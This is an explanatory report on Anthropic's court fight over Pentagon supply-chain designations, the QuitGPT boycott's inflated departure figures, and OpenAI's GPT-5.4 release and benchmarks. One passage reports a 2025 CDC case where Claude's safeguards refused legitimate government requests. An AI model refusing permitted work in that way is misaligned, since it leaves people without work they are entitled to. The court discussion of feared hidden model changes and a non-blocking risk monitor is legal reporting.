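Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which blocked all three measures before her while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

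On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

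Reports that a judge had blocked the designation and reports that a court had left it in force were both correct, because they referred to different designations. In practice, this favoured the Pentagon, which could exclude Claude under the 2018 Act throughout.

Many outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. The Clearinghouse's docket lists one brief supporting the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies.

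The judges' views were fairly clear by the hearing on 19 May. Katsas said the Pentagon would still have "this concern that the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision.

### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin's August ruling is a partial summary judgment. A judge can grant summary judgment, without a trial, when the parties do not dispute any fact that would change the result. Each side had asked for one and agreed that the written record was enough for a final decision, according to Roger Parloff, who covered the hearing for the legal site Lawfare.

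Anthropic won most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it due process. She also found that Hegseth had broken the rules for federal agency decisions. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for agencies that had taken no part in the ban. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, won on one claim because they had not clearly made a final decision.

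Lin concluded that the designation should be cancelled and that a permanent injunction was justified, but she left both to a separate order. Some reports nevertheless say she "set aside" the designation. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means.

On free speech, Lin relied mainly on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo, had counted the company's conduct in the press as part of the risk. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public, and the Pentagon had already granted the company a top secret facility clearance while the same restrictions were in force.

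The government responded that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms without speaking out. Lin held that the government had to prove this and had not. In another filing, the government had written that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if this was the concern, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

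Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read "sabotage" and "subvert" as referring to covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had only held to a position in public. She thought a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

The technical evidence also favored Anthropic. Michael had warned of "backdoors", but no one disputed that Anthropic has no access to models once they are deployed. The company also cannot see what the military types into Claude or use technical means to enforce its usage policy. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In court, the government dropped the idea of a shutdown during an operation and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that the Pentagon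 tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that any AI supplier poses the same risk.

The government's one concrete example of Claude refusing requests came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would interfere on purpose.

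Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He said that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress discussed any alternatives. Michael wrote the risk assessment even though the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin concluded that the national security explanation was a pretext. She cited Michael's "very close" email and the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos, a powerful model announced in April for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports in the court record, the agencies that began using Mythos included the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon.

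Thayer objected the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is the best argument for the Pentagon's position, but it mainly supports choosing another supplier, which Lin's ruling allowed.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

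Katsas and Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 Act, and Henderson dissented. The Act's definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions", but held that the definition does not require a bad motive.

Katsas also used this reading to answer Anthropic's evidence that it has no remote "kill switch". He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon has to keep installing new versions because it cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Lin had considered the same risk and thought testing could address it, but Katsas gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. He likewise allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" with Anthropic without first examining every contractor's use of Claude.

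Anthropic argued that the Pentagon wrongly claimed urgency to avoid giving it advance notice. The majority held that any such error was harmless. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, but Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his decision, so an earlier reply would apparently have made no difference. The majority also found that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the designation.

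On free speech, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

Henderson disagreed about the word "manipulate". It appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it must also mean an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not permit. In her view, Congress did not write the law to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

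She also worried that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat. This could apply to OpenAI, which says it kept control of the refusals trained into its models. If training a model to refuse some lawful requests counts as manipulating it, most AI companies create the risk that the Act describes, and the Pentagon can choose which of them to exclude.

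The majority reads "any person" more plainly, because Congress chose those words instead of "an adversary", but Henderson better explains why the other acts on the list are all hostile. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, also called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), because it leaves contractors less sure what could get them excluded.

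### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different definitions, so Anthropic could fall outside section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, and still fall under the 2018 Act, which concerns a "person" that might "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, the narrower statute. Neither court can overrule the other, and Lin had no power to review the designation under the 2018 Act.

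If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other federal agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for their other work.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had not. They differed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin looked at Trump's and Hegseth's posts as well as a designation, and at Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms. Katsas reviewed only the formal exclusion, and he discussed the company's support for AI regulation. But the Pentagon made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, and Michael's memo, which both courts used, lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press among its reasons. It is therefore difficult to accept that the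 contract term was the only cause.

They also disagreed about notice. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before giving Anthropic notice. She relied partly on an August decision by the D.C. Circuit itself about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The court refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Katsas could point out that Anthropic, unlike Hesai, had by then asked for reconsideration and failed. However, a secretary may be less open to persuasion after announcing a "final" decision.

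### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the court's decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit cases.

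The court had not decided the petition by 20 November. On that day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force in the meantime.

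### What was known on 5 March

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Anthropic had not yet sued over the designation, so no court had ruled on it. Hegseth had publicly described the designation in sweeping terms in a post, and Amodei had publicly described it much more narrowly, so contractors could not be sure which version the Pentagon would enforce. Anthropic had received notice of the designation but not the documents behind it. The order to remove Claude was still internal, if the Pentagon had issued it at all, and Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal was private.

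OpenAI's managers could see that their main rival was in serious trouble with the government, but they had no way to know that a judge would block much of the ban three weeks later and an appeals court would uphold the rest in September.

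## How many people left ChatGPT for Claude?

Nobody outside the two companies knows how many people left ChatGPT for Claude. OpenAI did not say at the time how many people cancelled plans or closed accounts over the Pentagon deal, and Anthropic did not say how many of its new users came from ChatGPT. Outsiders had to rely on market researchers' estimates, app store rankings, surveys and the boycott campaign's tally. The estimates show that far more Americans than usual deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude from 28 February. The campaign's tally of 1.5 million included everyone who had taken part in any way, even by sharing a post. Several outlets reported it that week as the number of users ChatGPT had lost, which it does not establish.

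### Deletions, daily use and reviews

Most press reports relied on Sensor Tower, a market research firm that estimates how many people download, use and delete phone apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the firm's US figures for the days around the deal. Each percentage below is a change from the day before, and a dash means Lee gave no figure.

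| US estimate | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% | – |

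The 295% figure is the increase in daily deletions from Friday to Saturday. If 1,000 people deleted ChatGPT on Friday, 3,950 did so on Saturday. The percentage would be the same whether the app had one million users or a hundred million, and it depends on how typical Friday's number of deletions was. Lee's longer comparison is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, daily deletions averaged 200% above the level of the previous 30 days, or three times that level, and they were still rising on 3 March.

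Lee also wrote that deletions had changed by an average of 9% a day over the previous month. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reported this as an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". Churn is the share of users who leave, and at that rate ChatGPT would lose half its users in about a week. Lee's figure is an average of daily changes in the number of deletions, and ordinary ups and downs can produce it. If deletions rise by half one day and fall by a third the next, they end where they started, but the average daily change is a rise of about 8%.

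Sensor Tower did not give the normal number of deletions, so converting its percentages into numbers of people requires a guess. Four days at three times the normal rate would add eight normal days' worth of deletions. For that extra to reach 1.5 million, the normal rate would have to be about 190,000 deletions a day.

Similarweb, another research firm, estimated that Americans downloaded ChatGPT 312,210 times on 1 March, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. If *b* was 190,000, Americans would normally delete the app about three times for every five downloads, which could be true of a free app that many people try once. But if *b* was 50,000, the extra deletions come to only 400,000. Hundreds of thousands of extra deletions seems a reasonable guess for the US over those four days, and 1.5 million would be towards the top of the range.

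OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users worldwide in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which it published on the day of the deal. 1.5 million is about 0.17% of that total, but American deletions are better compared with American users. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults from 3 to 6 March and found that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week. That is more than 80 million people, and 1.5 million would be a little under 2% of them.

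App deletions are an imperfect measure of how many people left ChatGPT. Someone who deletes the app can still use ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app later. Uninstall figures also miss people who cancel their plans but keep the free app, and people who stop opening the app without deleting it.

Daily use should show whether people stopped using ChatGPT, and by that measure the effect looks much smaller. The 13% fall in ChatGPT's US daily users came on a Saturday, when fewer people are working or studying. Lee put the number of daily users only 2% below the previous week's. She also reported that visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on Sunday 1 March than on Monday 23 February, but much of that drop may be the usual difference between a weekend and a working day. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily app users rose 3% on Monday 2 March.

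The reviews measure anger more than departures, since anyone can leave one star and keep the app. The numbers were also small at first. Lee reported more than 5,000 one-star reviews on 2 March, a rise of 480% in a day. Her percentages imply about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. So the 775% jump that many outlets quoted was fewer than 400 extra reviews, and a much larger rise came two days later. Online opinion moved the same way. Digiday reported that Pulsar, a firm that tracks it, scored OpenAI's coverage at 55.5 out of 100 for positivity before the deal and 49.3 afterwards, while Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9.

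### Claude's downloads and sign-ups

Claude reached first place among free iPhone apps in the US on Saturday 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. It had ranked 131st on 30 January and moved between the top 20 and the top 50 for much of February. It was already second by late Friday 27 February, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. OpenAI didn't announce its deal until that night, so Claude's climb to second must have had other causes, such as the publicity around Anthropic's refusal and Trump's ban.

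The ranking is a poor measure of the size of the two audiences. App store charts mainly reflect recent downloads, and people who already have ChatGPT don't need to download it again. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude also did less well on Android phones at first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Claude was fifth on Google Play on Monday 2 March, while ChatGPT was second. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time that same day. *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, called Claude the most popular app across all phone systems on Monday. Claude could have led overall while ranking fifth on Google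 Play if it was far enough ahead on iPhones.

Sensor Tower reported that Claude's downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, which means they roughly doubled from Thursday's level. ChatGPT's downloads changed much less. They rose 14% on Friday and fell 13% on Saturday, returning almost exactly to Thursday's level, and by Sunday they were about 6% below it.

Other firms got different numbers. Similarweb estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 69% on Sunday 1 March, to 185,510. It also estimated that ChatGPT's rose nearly 4% that day, while Sensor Tower estimated that they fell 5%. Apple and Google do not publish daily download counts for each app, so every firm builds its own estimate from data such as chart positions, samples of phones and figures that some developers share. The firms may also treat reinstalls differently or end the day at different hours. A sudden surge is especially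 hard to estimate, because a model fitted to normal weeks has little data on surges. A change of a few percent from one day to the next, like ChatGPT's, is therefore too small to interpret. All the firms agree that Claude's downloads rose steeply, and no published estimate conflicts with ChatGPT still being ahead on Sunday.

Anthropic's figures don't have this problem, because the company can count its accounts. A spokesperson said on Monday 2 March that sign-ups had hit an "all time record" the previous week, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* reported an X post by Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's experimental products, saying that more than a million people were signing up every day. These are new accounts worldwide. Anthropic did not say how many of those people had used ChatGPT, how many had stopped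 using it, or how many came back to Claude after the first day.

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 2 March that Claude's free users had grown by over 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Most of this growth came before the boycott. According to Digital Today, The Information had reported on 26 February, the day before OpenAI's deal, that free users were up 60% in a month and that daily sign-ups had tripled since November.

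### What the surveys found

Surveys avoid the guesswork about phones and include people who use a chatbot in a browser. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44% of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. The survey ran from 17 to 23 February, just before the dispute peaked.

Ipsos ran its survey with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and used a stricter measure by asking which services people had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% in early March and 4.4% in a fresh sample from 13 to 15 March, according to Epoch AI (2026). The US has roughly 270 million adults, so the difference is nearly four million people. The uncertainty is large, because only 50 to 90 people in each survey said they used Claude. The ranges Epoch AI gave, 2.4% to 3.6% and 3.7% to 5.2%, are only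 0.1 percentage points apart.

The early March survey is also a poor baseline. Its respondents described a week that included the boycott weekend, so some of them had probably just tried Claude for the first time. The true increase since mid-February may have been larger than 1.4 points, but Pew's figures can't confirm this because its "ever use" question is much looser.

Epoch AI tested whether each service's share had risen over three surveys ending in April. Only Claude's rise was statistically significant, and it would not have been after a standard correction for testing ten services at once. Epoch AI tested only for increases, so the results give no evidence on whether ChatGPT's share fell. The surveys did not cover why people used a service, and each had different respondents. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to measure switching directly, and nobody appears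 to have published such a study.

### How QuitGPT counted

QuitGPT, the campaign that urged people to leave ChatGPT, existed before the Pentagon deal. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports Trump. Futurism reported in February, before the deal, that the campaign claimed over 700,000 supporters, though Common Dreams wrote that the group went online shortly after Altman announced the deal.

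The organisers of QuitGPT kept the count themselves and included actions other than leaving ChatGPT. In February the campaign's website suggested quitting ChatGPT, cancelling a paid plan or spreading the word. In an unofficial copy of the site from that month, a footnote under the total defines people who had taken action as those who "Shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org". The sign-up form had several boxes to tick, only one of which was for visitors who had cancelled a subscription.

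TechRadar reported a much narrower count from the organisers that month: more than 17,000 people had pledged on the website that they had cancelled their subscriptions or would cancel them. If that count and the 700,000 figure date from about the same time, only about one supporter in forty had made that pledge.

After the deal, the boycott total rose to more than 1.5 million by 2 March. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, described these as people who had cancelled, shared boycott messages or signed up. Within days the total reached 2.5 million, which FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* described as people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. By the time it had passed four million, the site said it based the number on "website signatures, share counts on social media" and data on app use, according to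 Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

A total built this way can count the same person several times, once for signing, again for each post shared and again for deleting the app, unless the organisers removed duplicates. If the app data included estimates of uninstalls, the total also counted people who had never heard of QuitGPT.

Many outlets nevertheless reported the total as a number of lost users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, in Desperate Need of a Win, Launches GPT-5.4* said that ChatGPT "reportedly lost about 1.5 million users" after the deal. This cannot be right even if every supporter had left, because the campaign had already claimed 700,000 supporters two weeks before the deal. Chakraborty's *ChatGPT Loses 1.5 Million Users Amid Pentagon Deal* went further and reported 1.5 million cancelled subscriptions. NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT.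 Here's Why* said under the headline that users "pledge to quit" and in the summary below it that they "have left".

The confusion had already begun in February, when Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) presented pledges as departures in its headline, although the article explained that nobody had verified the number. The campaign's own wording may have encouraged some of this. According to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, the QuitGPT website claimed that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers, so that would have been about 3% of them.

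The organisers later gave a far lower estimate. In an interview for *Raving Against the Machine*, they said that four and a half million people had joined through social media and the petition, and that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. But the introduction to the same interview says that over four million people had cancelled. The 200,000 figure is unverified, and the organisers had a reason to want it high. It covers the whole campaign since the winter and represents about 0.4% of OpenAI's consumer subscribers. It does not include people who cancelled without any contact with QuitGPT.

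### Whether the boycott could hurt OpenAI

A few commentators thought even the inflated numbers were too small to matter. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, the blogger Alberto (2026) imagined ten million people leaving, which he considered an extreme case. If 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month. He calculated the loss as 0.33% of a 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion.

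That percentage is wrong. A loss of $10 million a month is $120 million a year, or 0.4% of $30 billion. If Alberto was comparing one month's loss with a year's revenue, the answer is 0.033%, a tenth of what he wrote. His breakdown of OpenAI's customers is also inaccurate. He divided 50 million subscribers into individuals, businesses and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the three groups add up to fewer than 40 million. OpenAI had reported 50 million consumer subscribers and another nine million paying business users.

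Correcting the sum hardly changes his conclusion. The assumption that 5% of the leavers were paying customers matters more. About 5% of all ChatGPT users pay, but QuitGPT specifically asked people to cancel paid plans, so its supporters may have been more likely than average to have one. Starting from cancellations gives a check that doesn't need this assumption. At $20 a month, the organisers' figure of 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or 0.16% of the target. The 1.5 million that MediaPost reported would cost $360 million, or 1.2%. OpenAI would notice the larger loss, but it would not threaten a company that announced $110 billion of new investment on the day of the deal.

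Alberto also used a threshold from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which groups of 20 people abandoned a shared convention once about a quarter of them pushed for a new one. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million. He conceded that the experiment concerned social conventions in small groups and that people might leave a product much more easily. The comparison is weak because a person can change chatbots without waiting for others.

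The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, thought this ease of switching was the campaign's main strength. Alberto quotes his argument that boycotts succeed when they are "narrow and easy", with one clear target and good alternatives. MediaPost was more doubtful, arguing that boycotts often fail even when people understand what they are buying and have alternatives, and that most AI users have neither that understanding nor an alternative. The claim that they have no alternative is hard to accept, since Gemini and Claude both had free versions. On the Friday of the deal, Anthropic had also introduced a simpler way for users to import their history from other chatbots.

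A boycott can also damage a company through bad publicity, which revenue estimates don't measure. Altman amended the contract on 2 March, well before any cancellations could have appeared in OpenAI's accounts. Lawyers, civil liberties groups and OpenAI's own employees were also pressing him then, so the boycott alone doesn't explain the change.

### Other reasons for the shift

ChatGPT was losing market share long before February 2026. Its share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia cited in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). Over the same year, Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and that of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Those two gains total about 24 points, about the same as ChatGPT's loss, so Claude played almost no part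 in the decline.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer users, because the market was growing. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that ChatGPT's mobile app had lost daily users in the US for four months in a row by February, and that its share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps had dropped from 57% to 42% since August. But OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. These claims can both be true, because Apptopia measured daily use of the phone app, while OpenAI counted new subscriptions and did not mention how many people had cancelled.

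Google had advantages unrelated to the Pentagon. It could offer Gemini to people through Android and Search, and it had released a strong new model, Gemini 3, and a popular image generator. In December, Altman was worried enough to declare an eight-week "code red" and tell staff to concentrate on the main products.

Claude's rise also began before the dispute became front-page news. Anthropic ran its first Super Bowl advertisement on 8 February, mocking ChatGPT for putting advertisements in its answers. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) gives estimates from Appfigures, another firm that tracks apps. Claude's daily downloads, apparently worldwide, rose from about 62,000 in mid-January to 116,000 when Anthropic began teasing the advertisement, 170,000 on the day of the game and 225,000 on 17 February. They had not dropped below 200,000 by 20 February. Downloads of the other large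 chatbot apps were flat or falling during the week of the game, so growing interest in AI generally doesn't explain the jump. Claude was still much smaller than ChatGPT. Appfigures estimated that Claude had about five million downloads in all of February, while ChatGPT had 56 million in January.

Anthropic's products were also attracting people. Weekly users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had doubled in the first six weeks of the year, according to a company announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic told The Information that Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, were driving the chatbot's growth because both came with a paid plan. The number of paying subscribers had more than doubled since October.

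Monthly figures for February mostly reflect this earlier growth, because only one day of the month, the 28th, came after OpenAI's deal. Similarweb estimated that Claude's monthly app users rose by 42.9% between January and February while ChatGPT's rose by 1.8%, according to AIgazine (2026). Apptopia estimated that Claude's share of US daily users rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February. March was the first full month that the boycott could affect. Apptopia estimated Claude's share at 10% in March, but GPT-5.4 was also released that month.

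Apptopia concluded that Claude's success was "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns" and not necessarily a show of support against the government. As evidence, it pointed out that Claude was also keeping more of its users, with monthly churn falling from 55% in August to 36% in February. People who downloaded the app only to make a point would not have caused that drop.

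This is a convincing explanation for the climb from 131st place into the top 20. It doesn't explain why downloads, already raised by advertising, doubled in two days at the end of the month, or why deletions of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled overnight. The Pentagon dispute changed that weekend while the slower causes did not, and one-star reviews rose at the same time.

Even so, some of the people who deleted ChatGPT will have switched to chatbots other than Claude. QuitGPT also recommended Gemini and several smaller, more private chatbots, and Lee reported that Gemini's US downloads also grew faster than usual, by 9% a day compared with an average of 2%. Others were probably using more than one chatbot already. Apptopia found in January that one in five AI users had several AI apps, so a person could start using Claude that weekend without leaving ChatGPT.

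## What did OpenAI release on 5 March, and for whom?

OpenAI designed GPT-5.4 mainly for people who use AI at work, and on the first day released it only to paying customers. Free users who had deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract could not have tried GPT-5.4 by returning to the free version that week.

### Who got the new model

GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in a long text called a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released two versions. The standard version is called "GPT-5.4 Thinking" in ChatGPT and "GPT-5.4" elsewhere, which is probably why The Next Web counted it as two models. GPT-5.4 Pro is for the hardest tasks and costs developers twelve times as much per token. Willison found in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (2026) that one drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took Pro almost five minutes and cost $1.55.

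| Customer | Access from 5 March |
|---|---|
| Free and Go (the cheapest paid plan) | None |
| Plus and Team | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Pro ($200 a month) | GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Enterprise | GPT-5.4 Pro, and Thinking if an administrator switched it on |
| Edu | GPT-5.4 Thinking if an administrator switched it on |
| Developers using the API | Both versions, with computer use and a million-token context window |
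| Codex users | GPT-5.4, with computer use and an experimental million-token window |

Free and Go users got a smaller model on 17 March, according to Engadget's *GPT-5.4 mini brings some of the smarts of OpenAI's latest model*.

Two of the most publicised features, a million-token context window and native computer use, were available only to developers, through the API and Codex. In ChatGPT, the context window stayed the same size as for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With computer use, a developer's program sends the model a screenshot, the model answers with a mouse click or some typing, and the program carries this out and sends the next screenshot. The developer can decide which actions need a person's approval. Computer use was new for a general-purpose OpenAI model, but Anthropic had offered a general-purpose model with it since October 2024, according to its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

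Developers also got "tool search", which lets GPT-5.4 receive a short list of outside tools, such as a calendar or a database, and look up a tool's full description when it needs one. Models normally receive a full description of every tool with each request. In OpenAI's test on 250 tasks, tool search cut token use by 47% without lowering accuracy.

The changes in ChatGPT were smaller. GPT-5.4 Thinking outlines its plan at the start of a long task, and the user can redirect it while it works. OpenAI also said the model was better at finding obscure information on the web and keeping track of earlier steps in a long conversation.

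GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens through the API, up from $1.75 for GPT-5.2, and $15 per million output tokens, up from $14. The Pro version's prices rose by the same proportions, to $30 and $180. The Next Web reported that OpenAI charged double the standard rate once the input passed 272,000 tokens.

OpenAI argued that GPT-5.4 needs fewer tokens for many tasks, which would offset some of the price increase. GPT-5.4 still cost 28% more to test than GPT-5.2 ($2,951, up from $2,304) for Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every major model through the same benchmarks, according to thezvi's review, *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*.

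### What the scores measured

Later models have since overtaken these March 2026 results. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 158.6 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 Pro beat it seven weeks later, according to Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*.

The percentages in the table come mostly from OpenAI's announcement. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. The banking score for Opus 4.6 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.4 model powers ChatGPT for Excel with finance-optimized reasoning*, and its other two scores come from *GPT-5.4 vs Claude Opus 4.6* on daily.dev, a developer site. A dash means none of these sources gave a score.

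| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work) | 83.0 | 70.9 | 70.9 | – |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 75.0 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 72.7 |
| OpenAI's investment banking test | 87.3 | 79.3 | 68.4 | 64.1 |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 56.0 | 54.0 | 59.5 | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 57.7 | 56.8 | 55.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) | 75.1 | 77.3 | 62.2 | 65.4 |

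OpenAI's GDPval test compares a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing an accounting spreadsheet, a sales presentation or a schedule for an urgent care clinic. GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of these comparisons. The tasks are separate and clearly specified, so the score doesn't measure what share of a job the model could do. GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2, but OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a slightly lower reasoning setting, which may explain part of the gap.

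The Next Web compared GDPval with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long, multi-step jobs in banking, consulting and law. GPT-5.4 ranked first there too, but in January the best models had completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on their first attempt.

OSWorld-Verified tests computer use with hundreds of tasks in real programs, such as Chrome and LibreOffice, on a simulated computer. GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks, slightly more than the 72.4% researchers had reported for people. OpenAI emphasised the improvement from GPT-5.2's 47.3%. However, GPT-5.3-Codex, released only a month before GPT-5.4, scored 74.0% when OpenAI reran it with full-resolution images. Its earlier score was 64.7%, so the sharper images alone added about nine points. Nearly all the progress since GPT-5.2 had therefore come before GPT-5.4, which made the ability available in a general-purpose model.

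The investment banking test covers spreadsheet work that a junior analyst might do. OpenAI wrote the test and worked with finance professionals to improve GPT-5.4 on similar tasks, so a high score is unsurprising. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on FinanceAgent, a test from the outside firm Vals AI. The two tests measure different skills, and the evidence for a big improvement in finance applies mainly to building spreadsheets.

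OpenAI also called GPT-5.4 its most factual model. On prompts where users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its whole answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying error rates. If the users had been complaining about older models' answers, the test consisted of questions those models were bad at, which would make a new model look better. OpenAI's claim also covered only its own models. On Artificial Analysis's factual test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, GPT-5.4 scored 10, Opus 4.6 scored 14, and a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33, according to thezvi.

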